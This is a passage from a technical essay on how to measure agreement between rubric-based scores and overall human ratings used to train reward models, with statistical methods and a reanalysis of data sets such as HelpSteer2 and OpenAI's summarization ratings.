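| Rule from A or overall rating from B, standard from D | Agreement with the standard | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.51 |

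The intervals come from Fisher's transformation, which turns a correlation r into z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. The 95% interval for z is roughly z ± 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of answers, and converting both ends back to correlations gives the interval for r. Researchers should correlate single ratings and then average the correlations. If they averaged each group's two ratings first, the different-rater figure in the model would be 0.75.

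The gap between 0.80 and 0.60 mostly reflects rater-specific bias, but part of it may arise because raters in C did both tasks, while those in A and B did only one. Because two members of C scored each answer, researchers can correlate one member's rule total with the other member's overall rating. If that correlation is also 0.60, doing both tasks made no difference. If it is 0.70, half of the gap comes from doing both tasks, perhaps because everyone in C learned from filling in the criteria to base the overall rating on them.

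The gap between the raters' agreement with each other (0.60) and a single rating's correlation with group D (0.40) equals the pool-wide bias only because the model's standard gets 0.4 of its variance from quality. If group D measured quality without error, the correlation would be 0.63. That is higher than the agreement between raters, although a fifth of each rating's variance would still be pool-wide bias. It is safer to square the correlation and divide by the share of the standard's variance that comes from quality. This gives 0.40²/0.4 = 0.40 for the model's standard and 0.63²/1 = 0.40 for the perfect one. Quality therefore accounts for 0.40 of a rating's variance in both cases, and the other 0.20 on which raters agree is pool-wide bias. Researchers can't calculate the share of the standard's variance that comes from quality using the ratings, so they have to estimate it from how the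 standard works, starting with how often two fact-checkers reach the same verdict.

Outside standards are expensive, but checking only a small subset of answers makes this last estimate very imprecise. If group D checks 100 answers, the confidence interval around 0.40 runs from 0.22 to 0.55. With 50 answers it runs from 0.14 to 0.61, so the study couldn't rule out that the standard agrees with raters as well as raters agree with each other. Even if D checked all 200, the study would detect a true drop from 0.60 to 0.40 only about three times in four. That calculation treats the two correlations as independent, which somewhat overstates the uncertainty. Researchers should also recalculate the other correlations on the checked answers alone, since those answers may vary more or less in quality than the full set.

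The checked subset is still worth the effort. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which human labels are right for 90% of items. A classifier that is always right agrees with those labels 90% of the time. So does a classifier that repeats all the human errors and adds as many of its own, which makes it right only 80% of the time. The two classifiers can't be distinguished by their agreement with the human labels, but a modest number of checked items would probably be enough to tell them apart.

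### Choosing the answers

The answers should come from several models, including weak ones, because correlations shrink when all the answers are about equally good. Too much variety inflates the correlations. If the researchers add enough terrible answers to raise the variance in quality from 0.4 to 1.6, agreement between different raters rises from 0.60 to 0.82, even though the raters' judgment hasn't improved. The answers should vary in quality as much as those the reward model will score in use, and the researchers should report this spread with the correlation.

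Using four answers to each prompt lets researchers compare answers to the same question. But 200 answers to 50 prompts usually carry less information than answers to 200 separate prompts, so the intervals in the table are probably too narrow. Researchers can get more accurate intervals with a bootstrap. They draw 50 prompts at random with replacement, keep all four answers to each, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this a few thousand times to see how much the correlation varies.

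### Assigning the raters

Differences in harshness between raters affect the correlations in this design because different raters score different answers. They would have no effect if each rater scored every answer. Suppose these differences add 0.25 to the variance of each rating, and each rater is equally harsh in both tasks. Same-rater agreement then rises from 0.80 to 0.84, because a harsh rater in group C gives low totals and low overall ratings to the same answers. Different-rater agreement falls from 0.60 to 0.48. The gap nearly doubles, although the raters differ no more than before about which answers are better.

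Employing many raters also makes the result depend less on who the raters are. Fisher's intervals account only for chance in which answers the researchers sampled. If groups A and B had only one rater each, the result could depend heavily on those two people, however many answers they scored.

Agreement can also depend on who is in the pool of raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges' estimates of the quality of news summaries with people's. For the larger models, the rank correlation was 0.41 with a pool of three experts and five crowd workers, and 0.69 with the experts alone. The experts may have been more accurate or may have shared more of the models' standards, and the correlation doesn't show which.

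#### Order and priming

Singer and LeMahieu (2011), in *The Effect of Scoring Order on the Independence of Holistic and Analytic Scores*, used almost the same groups on school essays, but without an outside standard. Teachers scored 257 essays by pupils in grades 6 to 8, sampled across levels of performance. They scored each essay overall, on six criteria, or on both in either order, using a six-point scale.

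| Task | Mean overall score | Mean of the six criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria first, then overall | 3.00 | 3.11 |
| Overall first, then criteria | 2.77 | 2.86 |
| Separate raters for each task | 2.79 | 2.81 |

Raters who gave the overall score first gave nearly the same scores as those who gave only an overall score, while raters who scored the criteria first gave higher scores both overall and on the criteria. One teacher who scored the criteria first said that adding the overall score felt "like icing on the cake". Another, who gave the overall score first, had to remind herself that the scores did not have to match.

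Singer and LeMahieu recommend asking for the overall score before the criterion scores. Their evidence is weaker than their significance tests suggest, because only six teachers scored the criteria first and the tests treated essays, not teachers, as the units. If those six teachers were lenient, that could have produced much of the difference in scores between the two orders. But spelling and grammar scores barely differed, which is some evidence that leniency wasn't the only cause. The study also compares average scores, so it doesn't establish how much order changes a correlation.

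Order may matter less in other settings. Replication Index, a blog on the reliability of psychological research, cites a 2005 meta-analysis that found earlier questions had small and inconsistent effects on how satisfied people say they are with their lives, although some psychologists have argued that even trivial earlier events and questions have strong effects. Because group C does the tasks in random order, researchers can measure the effect of order by calculating same-rater agreement separately for each order. Groups A and B provide ratings that the other task couldn't have influenced.

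#### Blinding

Raters should not know which model wrote an answer. If most of them admire a famous model, their admiration raises both the criterion scores and the overall ratings they give its answers, creating a bias most of the raters share. Removing the model's name isn't enough if the answer mentions it or uses recognisable formatting.

Raters should not see the rule's score either. If a rater's own judgement correlates with that score at 0.60, and the rater then moves their rating a fifth of the way towards it, the correlation rises to 0.73. A study of automated raters, *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026), suggests that such influence can be large. Feedback from earlier readers or judges raised scores in every configuration, and in one system different reader feedback moved helpfulness ratings by about 16 percentage points. The order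 of the ratings could stay much the same while their level shifted, so a high rank correlation does not prove that blinding worked.

### Repeat ratings and deliberate mismatches

When the same person gives both scores, the scores may agree because of the rater's lasting habits or passing moods. To separate the two, researchers can ask some members of group C to rate 40 of the answers again two weeks later, without seeing their first ratings. In the model, the rule total from the first session should correlate at 0.80 with the overall rating from the second. If the two scores from a single session correlate above 0.80, the excess is noise that carried over from one task to the other.

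Forty answers give only a rough estimate, with an interval of about 0.65 to 0.89 around a correlation of 0.80. Repeating more answers would narrow the interval.

The study also needs a discriminant check, which tests whether scores differ when they should. One method is to pair some fluent answers with the wrong prompts. Relevance scores should then fall sharply, while grammar scores should stay about the same. If relevance scores barely fall, the raters probably didn't compare the answer with the prompt. If grammar scores fall too, the raters probably let a poor general impression lower them, which is a direct sign of halo.

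Researchers can run other checks by changing one fact in a good answer or making a correct answer clumsier. They should keep all these altered answers out of the main correlation. Including twenty obviously irrelevant answers, for example, would make the agreement look better than it is on ordinary answers, because nearly everyone would give them low scores.

### Calculating the agreement

If developers fit the rule's weights to overall ratings, they must test the weights on other answers, because fitting can produce apparent agreement by chance. With 20 criteria and 50 answers, a standard regression on pure noise explains about 41% of the variance on average, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64. With five criteria and 200 answers, it explains about 2.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.16. The test answers should come from new prompts, since another answer to the same prompt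 may raise the same issues. The test ratings should come from new raters, so that fitting one person's tastes doesn't inflate the measured agreement. New raters from the same pool still share its biases, so if the pool favors confident prose, weights that reward it will pass this test.

#### Within a prompt or across prompts

A correlation across all 200 answers can be high because the rule's scores reflect how difficult each prompt is. If half the variance in both scores lies between prompts and the average scores for each prompt agree perfectly, the overall correlation is 0.50 even when the rule ranks the four answers to each prompt at random. The within-prompt comparison matters more because reward models are mostly used to compare answers to the same prompt. Researchers can measure within-prompt agreement by subtracting each prompt's average from its four scores before correlating them.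 Since each rater scores all four answers to a prompt, this also removes differences in severity between raters.

Another statistic is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the rule puts in the same order as the overall ratings. Four answers per prompt make six pairs, so 50 prompts provide 300 pairs. If both scores follow bell curves, a correlation r corresponds to an expected accuracy of ½ + arcsin(r)/π, with the arcsine in radians. Correlations of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 correspond to about 80%, 70% and 63%, while guessing gives 50%. Accuracy is easier to interpret than correlation, but it ignores how far apart the answers are, and researchers can raise it by leaving out close pairs.

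Researchers must decide whether and how to count ties. Suppose raters on a five-point scale give equal marks in 90 of the 300 pairs, and the rule agrees with them on 150 of the other 210. Its accuracy is 71% if ties are excluded, 65% if each tie counts as half correct, and 50% if ties count as errors. Researchers should choose one method before seeing the results and report the number of ties.

#### The human ceiling

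Researchers should report the agreement between group B's two raters beside the agreement between the rule and B. A correlation of 0.60 between the rule and B is a stronger result if the two raters also correlate at only 0.60. A rule based on several criteria can agree with B more closely than the raters agree with each other, because some noise cancels out in the rule's total.

When raters disagree because of legitimate differences in judgement, Resnick and colleagues advise scoring a system against each rater separately and averaging the results, rather than scoring it against the majority vote. They also propose measuring "rater equivalence", the smallest number of people whose combined judgement outperforms the system. A result of three means that it takes three people to outperform the system, which is easier to interpret than a correlation of 0.64.

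*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a formal test of whether a model can replace human raters. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out each rater in turn and measures whether the model or that rater comes closer to the others' ratings, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters. Group B has only two raters per answer, so the researchers would need a third rater on part of the set to use this test.

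Both methods use the human group's judgement as the target. Calderon and colleagues explicitly assume that true labels are unavailable and approximate them with the group's collective ratings. If everyone in the group trusts confident prose, a model that shares this weakness has an advantage over a person who checks the facts.

### Generalizability theory

Differences between raters can also be useful information, and generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. In the simplest version,

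rating = average + answer effect + rater effect + remainder

The answer effect is the part of an answer's rating that raters share, the rater effect is each rater's severity, and the remainder combines a rater's particular reaction to an answer with noise. Having each rater score the same answers more than once can separate that reaction from the noise.

With variances of 0.60 for answers, 0.25 for severity and 0.40 for the remainder, the reliability of an average of n raters is

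for ranking answers: 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40/n)

for the exact score: 0.60 / [0.60 + (0.25 + 0.40)/n]

*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) calls these relative and absolute reliability. The relative formula omits severity because it applies when the same raters score every answer, so a harsh rater lowers all the scores equally. With two raters, relative reliability is 0.75 and absolute reliability is 0.65. A developer who uses a fixed pass mark needs the absolute figure, since an answer could fail just because both its raters were harsh.

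Once a pilot study has estimated the variances, researchers can use them in a decision study, which calculates the reliability of designs they haven't tried. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses one to examine whether an audit of chatbots' brand recommendations needs more repeated queries, more models or both. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in actual use.

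The method can also show that adding test questions won't fix noisy results. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), people who evaluate chatbots reflexively respond to noise this way, but more questions can't reduce every part of the error. For example, if a judge favours one chatbot's style, that preference recurs on every new question. Averaging over more judges reduces this error if their preferences differ.

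Adding judges doesn't help either if they all have the same preference, because the 0.60 for answers includes any bias the whole pool shares. Researchers could recruit from several pools and estimate how much the answer effects differ between them. This would reveal a bias found in only some pools, but a bias common to all of them would remain in the answer effect.

### The many-facet Rasch model

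Generalizability theory estimates how much raters differ on the whole. The many-facet Rasch model estimates how severe each rater is and adjusts the scores accordingly. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that rater j gives answer n the mark k on criterion i, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next mark down. The answer's quality is θₙ, the criterion's difficulty is δᵢ and the rater's severity is ρⱼ. The threshold τⱼₖ measures how reluctant rater j is to move up to mark k, which allows for raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

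The right-hand side is measured in logits, or log-odds, as in the Bradley-Terry model. If it totals 1, a rater who gives one of the two neighbouring marks has a 73% chance of giving the higher one. For a rater who is one logit more severe, the total is 0 and the two marks are equally likely.

In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues applied a version of the model to five people's safety ratings of 100 chatbot conversations. The most and least severe raters were 2.49 logits apart, so their odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring marks to the same conversation on the same question differed by a factor of 12. High marks meant harm in this data set, so the most "severe" rater reported the least harm. The model also assumes that all the questions measure a single quality, but the six safety questions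 did not behave that way. A scoring rule that combines correctness with tact could violate the same assumption.

The model needs overlap between raters. If two people score a set of answers that nobody else scores, low marks could mean harsh raters or poor answers. Researchers should therefore vary the pairings in the 200-answer study so that each rater shares some prompts with several others. They should also fit one model to group A's criterion scores and another to group B's overall ratings, then correlate the two sets of quality estimates. Treating the overall rating as one more criterion would merge the two measures they want to compare.

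#### Correcting human labels

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tested the correction on ratings that OpenAI collected for a study of summaries. Fifteen people rated summaries of news articles on seven-point scales for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models trained in various ways. Where two people rated the same summary, their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Weighted kappa corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements most.

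Most raters had severities near zero, but three were consistently lenient and three were mostly harsh. One of the harsh raters also kept to the middle of the scale. In the raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the trained models, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback moved above both of them and above the human-written reference summaries. Harsh raters had scored at least one of these two models, so its low raw average was partly due to which raters it happened to get.

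That is good evidence that raters differed enough to matter, but weaker evidence for the new ranking. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a version of the model that included the source as a factor, so they fitted the model separately for each source. Comparisons between sources therefore depend on the separate fits having the same zero point. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, and no outside standard confirms that the corrected order is more accurate.

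The correction can't remove a bias that all the raters share. Suppose that everyone gives answer n extra credit, bₙ, for sounding confident. The formula becomes

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = (θₙ + bₙ) − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ

The ratings depend only on the sum θₙ + bₙ, so the model's estimate of the answer's quality is that sum, and the model fits the data as well as before. A bias that affects only the correctness scores may show up as poor fit, but so would answers that are clear but wrong. The model also can't detect shared harshness, because adding one logit to every answer's quality and every rater's severity doesn't change the predictions.

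Comparing models with reference values from another source can expose part of the problem. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fixed the hatefulness of online comments at values estimated from human ratings, then measured how severe language models were by comparison. This shows how the models differ from people, but it can't reveal a bias they share, because the reference values already contain it.

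### Auditing changes in the raters' state

The Rasch model in this form also assumes that a rater's severity stays the same throughout the study. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose looking for changes. They hypothesize that prolonged stress, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm, makes raters prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Raters with the same employer, workload and material might change in the same direction at the same time.

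Suppose a fraction f of judgements come from raters in the altered state, and that the state raises the probability of preferring a certain kind of answer by δ. The average preference then shifts by f × δ. If f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, a pair of answers that would have split raters 50–50 splits them 53–47. Collecting more judgements under the same conditions does not remove the shift.

Correlation among raters is a separate problem because it makes a large workforce less informative than it looks. For clusters of m raters whose judgements correlate at c, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)c. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These values are illustrative because nobody has measured the correlation among people who rate chatbot answers.

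An auditor with access to rater identities and timestamps would check whether preferences drift during a session, change after distressing material, or change in many raters together. Preferences that stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and changes in instructions would count against the hypothesis. Companies rarely release such records, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose an audit of finished models. It would give each model 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five answers to each. Automated measures would record features such as how early an answer offers validation and how often it redirects the user to other help.

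The proposal reports no results yet. The audit of finished models couldn't identify what caused an emotional style, because a company might have trained for it deliberately. Most of the direct evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from rating chatbot answers.

Researchers can easily adopt some of the idea in the 200-answer study by recording when each rating took place, running groups A, B and C over the same days, and presenting the prompts in a different random order to each rater. The random order keeps a late-session change in standards from falling on the same answers every time. These records can reveal a bias that grows, fades or follows particular material, but not one that stays constant, as when raters trust confident prose as much at the end of the study as they did before it began. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly point out that the usual test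 of a reward model on held-out preferences can't reveal the bias if those preferences come from the same affected raters.

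## Data sets in which the same people gave both ratings

Few published data sets separate the raters as groups A and B do. In most data sets with both kinds of rating, the same person scored an answer on the criteria and judged it overall in one sitting, as in group C. The best-known examples date from 2020 to 2024, and the models that wrote the answers are obsolete, so the exact figures may not hold for answers from current models.

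### HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

The chip company NVIDIA released two such data sets for training reward models. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built the first, *HelpSteer*, by collecting 10,459 prompts and having one language model write four answers to each. About 200 raters in the United States took a training course and a test on 35 sample answers, then scored the model's answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness (the overall rating), correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each answer had one rater, who scored it without comparing it with the other three. The finished data set has 37,120 rated answers.

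The first data set had only one rater per answer, so nobody could measure how well the raters agreed. The second, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), used about 1,000 raters, and at least three scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more raters scored the answer. Each prompt had two answers from different sources, and a rater scored both, one after the other. The sources included several generations of NVIDIA's models, a model from Mistral, and people.

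NVIDIA and its contractor, Scale AI, then discarded about half of all ratings, leaving 21,362 answers. For each answer, they kept the three ratings that agreed most. They also removed raters who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, they dropped about a tenth of the samples, whose helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points.

| | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 weighted kappa, at first | HelpSteer2 weighted kappa, after filtering |
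|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | | | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.342 | 0.548 |

In the first data set, the four criteria together explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone, which correlates with helpfulness at 0.8525, explains 72.7%. Wang and colleagues took the combined result as a comprehensive account of what makes an answer helpful, but the other three criteria add only about 0.3 percentage points. Coherence correlates with helpfulness at 0.63 yet adds almost nothing, which can happen only if it also correlates with correctness, at roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

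### Why the correlation rose from 0.85 to 0.94

Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became a stronger predictor of helpfulness because the newer answers were nearly all coherent. The average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, up from 3.30. They argue that once every answer reads well, helpfulness depends more on factual accuracy.

That is plausible, but a wider spread of scores would explain much of the rise. The standard deviation of the helpfulness scores grew from 0.98 in HelpSteer to 1.27 in HelpSteer2, probably because the answers came from many sources instead of one model. In HelpSteer, helpfulness scores varied around the values predicted from correctness with a standard deviation of 0.51 points. If that scatter had stayed the same in HelpSteer2, the wider spread would have given a correlation of 0.92. The scatter also fell, to 0.42 points, as one might expect when each score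 is an average of three ratings.

The definitions also overlap. HelpSteer2's guidelines describe helpfulness as the "overall quality rating", and correctness includes completeness. An answer gets full marks for correctness only if it includes all necessary details and completes the task, and it gets zero if it is irrelevant to the prompt, so "factuality" is too narrow a name for correctness. A careful rater would give an irrelevant answer low marks for both. The two scores do sometimes differ in the guidelines. In one worked example, the one-word answer "No" gets 4 for both, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 4 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness.

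Scoring two answers in sequence may also have made the ratings depend on each other. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a paper mainly about using reward models to select answers across prompts, reports how much of the variation in scores lay between prompts. For helpfulness, the share fell from 24% in HelpSteer to 2% in HelpSteer2, and for correctness from 29% to 7%. One possible reason is that raters scored each answer relative to the other, even for correctness, which shouldn't depend on the other answer. But the prompts, models and raters also changed between the data sets, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

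The remaining possible explanation is a halo effect. The low correlations for complexity and verbosity don't count against it, because a high score on those scales is neither good nor bad, so a favourable impression wouldn't clearly raise or lower them. A high correctness score, however, is good. If a rater's general impression affected both correctness and helpfulness ratings, the correlation between them could exceed the ceiling set by reliability.

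### Comparing 0.94 with the ceiling

The ceiling depends on how reliable a single rating is. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski put this at 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness, which they define as "one annotator against the others". The Spearman-Brown formula converts these figures into the reliability of an average of n raters:

reliability of the average = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of a single rating. With three raters, 0.62 becomes 0.83 and 0.63 becomes 0.84. The ceiling for two scores with independent errors is therefore √(0.83 × 0.84), or about 0.83.

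Other estimates of reliability give different ceilings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report two more estimates for helpfulness, which the table also uses for correctness on the assumption that it is equally reliable. The last row uses NVIDIA's kappas after filtering as reliabilities.

| Estimate | Reliability of one rating | Ceiling for averages of three |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 0.48 | 0.73 |
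| One annotator against the others | 0.62 and 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Only the three raters kept for each answer | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| NVIDIA's kappas after filtering | 0.791 and 0.793 | 0.92 |

The reported correlation of 0.943 is above all four ceilings. None of the papers compares it with a ceiling, and the comparison is only approximate. "One annotator against the others" could mean one rater against the others' average. A single rating would then be less reliable than 0.62, and the ceiling would drop to about 0.79. But Modrzejewski and Radzikowski convert 0.62 into 0.83 for an average of three, so they treat it as the reliability of one rating.

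The 0.943 in *HelpSteer2* very probably comes from averaged scores, since the released scores are rounded means of the three ratings that agreed most, but the paper doesn't say so outright. If it came from single ratings, the ceiling would be between 0.48 and 0.79, and the excess would be even larger.

The highest ceiling is probably too high, because filtering raises kappa partly by keeping answers on which raters agreed by chance. Suppose three raters chose their scores by rolling dice, and a researcher kept only the answers on which the rolls were close together. Kappa would be high, but new raters would match those scores only by chance. The 0.83 ceiling is probably too low, because it describes raters before all the filtering, while the 0.943 comes from the filtered data. A fair ceiling probably lies between the two.

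#### How much of the correlation is halo?

The excess means that raters carried some of their own errors from one score to the other. A simple equation shows how much. Let t be the correlation between the parts of the two scores that other raters would reproduce, and e the correlation between the errors in the two scores. With the reliabilities of 0.83 and 0.84,

0.943 = 0.833 × t + 0.167 × e

e must be 0.66 if t is 1, and 0.91 if t is 0.95. With the kappas, the weights are 0.92 and 0.08, so e must be 0.29 if t is 1, and 0.86 if t is 0.95. These shared errors could be halo, but could also come from a rater's general harshness, a passing mood or a wish to look consistent.

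The equation also limits how much rater-specific error can explain. Even if e were 1, so that each rater's errors were the same in both scores, t would still have to be at least 0.93. What the raters have in common therefore contributes at least 0.78 to the correlation of 0.943. Halo peculiar to individual raters, or something like it, exists in these data, but it isn't the main reason the correlation is high.

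The same assumptions predict what single ratings would show:

| Correctness compared with helpfulness | Using the reliabilities from *Poolwise* | Using NVIDIA's kappas |
|---|---|---|
| Both scores from one rater | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Scores from two different raters | 0.58 to 0.62 | 0.74 to 0.79 |

A researcher with the individual ratings could check this directly by correlating one rater's correctness score with another rater's helpfulness score for the same answer. The predicted same-rater figures are close to the 0.85 in HelpSteer, where one person gave both scores.

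With t at 0.93 or more, raters as a group hardly distinguished correctness from helpfulness. Correct answers may in fact be the helpful ones, the overlapping definitions may have produced the match, or most raters may have trusted fluent answers and scored them higher on both scales. The calculation can't separate these explanations because it can't detect a bias shared across the pool. The guidelines told raters who couldn't verify an answer's key information to tick a low-confidence box, but these raters still gave the answer a correctness score.

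Near-duplicate ratings make the weights in a scoring rule hard to test. For one stage of training, Wang and colleagues combined a reward model's scores as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. The rule includes the overall rating as one of its terms. If the rule were applied to the human ratings, swapping the helpfulness and correctness weights would give totals that correlate with the original ones at more than 0.999, so overall ratings could hardly show which weights are better.

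### What filtering for agreement keeps

Filtering can also strengthen a bias that most raters share. Suppose a confident answer contains a mistake. Two raters miss it and give the answer 4 for helpfulness, while a third notices it and gives the answer 1. The gap is more than two points, so two more raters join. One misses the mistake and also gives a 4, and the other catches it. The procedure keeps the three ratings that agree most, which are now all 4s, and discards the ratings from both raters who found the mistake, so the answer passes the final check with perfect agreement.

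We don't know how often this happened. Many discarded ratings were presumably careless, and removing them would make the data more accurate. But kappa would rise in either case, so the rise from 0.465 to 0.791 doesn't show which kind of rating NVIDIA removed.

The follow-up paper *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a third judgement from the same raters. After scoring both answers, each rater said which was better and by how much, on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Agreement in the filtered data is strong partly because filtering removed the hard cases. The raw preferences had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropping pairs on which they still differed widely raised it to 0.843, and then removing pairs whose average preference rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

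Preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two answers' helpfulness scores. The same people made both overall judgements in one sitting, so this is still evidence from group C. The five-point scale loses some information, since raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score. The preferred answer had the lower helpfulness score in only 121 of the 6,667 training pairs that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski prepared from these data.

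### Summaries and help-desk conversations

Instructions can tie overall ratings to the criteria even more directly. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI project on training with human preferences, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish later corrected the ratings of the news summaries for severity. The instructions said that overall quality could include "all of the above axes of quality" and anything else the rater thought important. Raters who followed them would base their overall ratings partly on the criteria, which guarantees some agreement.

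Stiennon and colleagues found that coverage correlated strongly with overall quality across models, while all the models scored high for coherence. They compared each model's average scores. Averaging over many summaries removes most of the noise, so the correlation could be close to 1 even if coverage were a poor guide to the quality of any single summary. And because coherence hardly varied, we can't tell from these data how much raters would care about it if some summaries were garbled.

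Raters gave the first three sentences of a news article an average overall score of 6.23, compared with 5.54 for the human-written reference summary. The copied sentences were about 50% longer, and longer summaries tended to score higher for coverage. The preference for copied sentences was surprising, so the researchers examined 143 cases and found 20 in which raters had favoured the copied sentences by at least three points. In 13 of the 20, the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The article provides something close to a standard independent of the ratings, at least for checking whether a summary contains added claims.

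Raters can also judge a less accurate summary to be better overall. In one example, a woman without a mother in her life worries that she will cry while shopping for a wedding dress and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary wrongly stated that she had doubts about trying on dresses, but it also mentioned her problems with the bridal party. The other was accurate but covered only the crying. Four raters chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this example because it was hard, so it doesn't show how often raters prefer a less accurate summary.

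The project also shows how a pool of raters comes to share a standard. The researchers trained the raters using their own judgements, kept those who agreed with them often enough, and dismissed the weakest performers. On a set of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the training worked, but if the researchers had a blind spot, the training could have passed it on to all the raters.

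Stiennon and colleagues found that their attempts to filter the data generally made the reward model less accurate, and that leaving out raters with poorer agreement did not help. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, however, considered agreement crucial for training. The projects used different tasks and kinds of rating, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they count against treating low agreement as proof of a bad rating.

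#### Predicting each rater separately

Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, tried to preserve the differences between raters. They generated 250 conversations in which a simulated user asked a chatbot for help with Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. For each conversation, three people from a pool of 24 professional raters answered eight questions about qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations. A ninth question asked how satisfied the user would be overall, on a scale from 1 to 4. After quality checks, the researchers had 741 sets of ratings.

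GPT-3.5 separately answered the same nine questions, and a small neural network learned to predict each person's ratings from those answers. Some of the network's weights applied to all raters and others to a single rater each, so it could learn both what people generally liked and how each person used the scale.

The network predicted overall satisfaction with a root-mean-square error below 0.5 points, about half the error of the language model's unadjusted rating. Root-mean-square error measures the typical size of errors, with extra weight on large ones. Adjusting the language model's overall rating to each person without the eight criteria helped, but predictions were still poor. The criteria therefore added useful information, unlike the three minor criteria in HelpSteer.

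This is stronger evidence for the criteria than a same-rater correlation, because the criterion answers came from the language model, so a rater's mood on the day couldn't affect both sides of the comparison. But the network learned from that rater's earlier scores, so it could reproduce the rater's lasting biases. Its shared weights could also reproduce biases common to all 24 raters.

An error of 0.5 points is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the ratings varied. It would correspond to a correlation of about 0.78 if the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, but about 0.55 if the standard deviation were 0.6.

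Hashemi and colleagues model a rater's answers to different questions as independent once the conversation is known. They suggest a possible extension, resembling halo, in which all the answers depend on a hidden variable such as the rater's mood while reading that conversation.

### How large are rater effects elsewhere?

Organisational psychologists have much more data on the difference between one rater and two. *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) analysed two data sets that together covered 4,492 managers. Each manager received ratings on three aspects of performance from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves.

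| Source of variation in the ratings | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater's tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

As in the variance model, we can turn these shares into rough correlations. Scores from two different raters would correlate at about 0.21 in the first data set and 0.25 in the second, or slightly more if the raters had the same relationship to the manager. Two scores from one rater could correlate at about 0.83 in the first and 0.78 in the second. In these data, a same-rater correlation comes much more from the rater than from the person being rated.

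Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is There a General Factor in Ratings of Job Performance?*, combined 90 years of studies. After correcting for measurement error, they found that halo inflated same-rater correlations between different aspects of performance by 33% for supervisors and 63% for peers. If the correlation without halo were 0.50, a supervisor's ratings would show 0.67 and a peer's 0.82. Yet after they removed halo and other errors, one general factor accounted for 60% of the variance. HelpSteer2 has the same combination of rater-specific error and a strong common component. In both cases, that component may include shared bias as well as quality. Most colleagues might overrate a manager who is good company, for example.

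The job figures probably overstate the problem for chatbots. A boss and a subordinate see different parts of a manager's work and may have liked or disliked the person for years, while everyone who rates a chatbot's answer reads the same text. The predicted gap for HelpSteer2, roughly 0.9 against 0.6 or 0.8, is smaller than the gap for managers.

### Is the overall rating itself stable?

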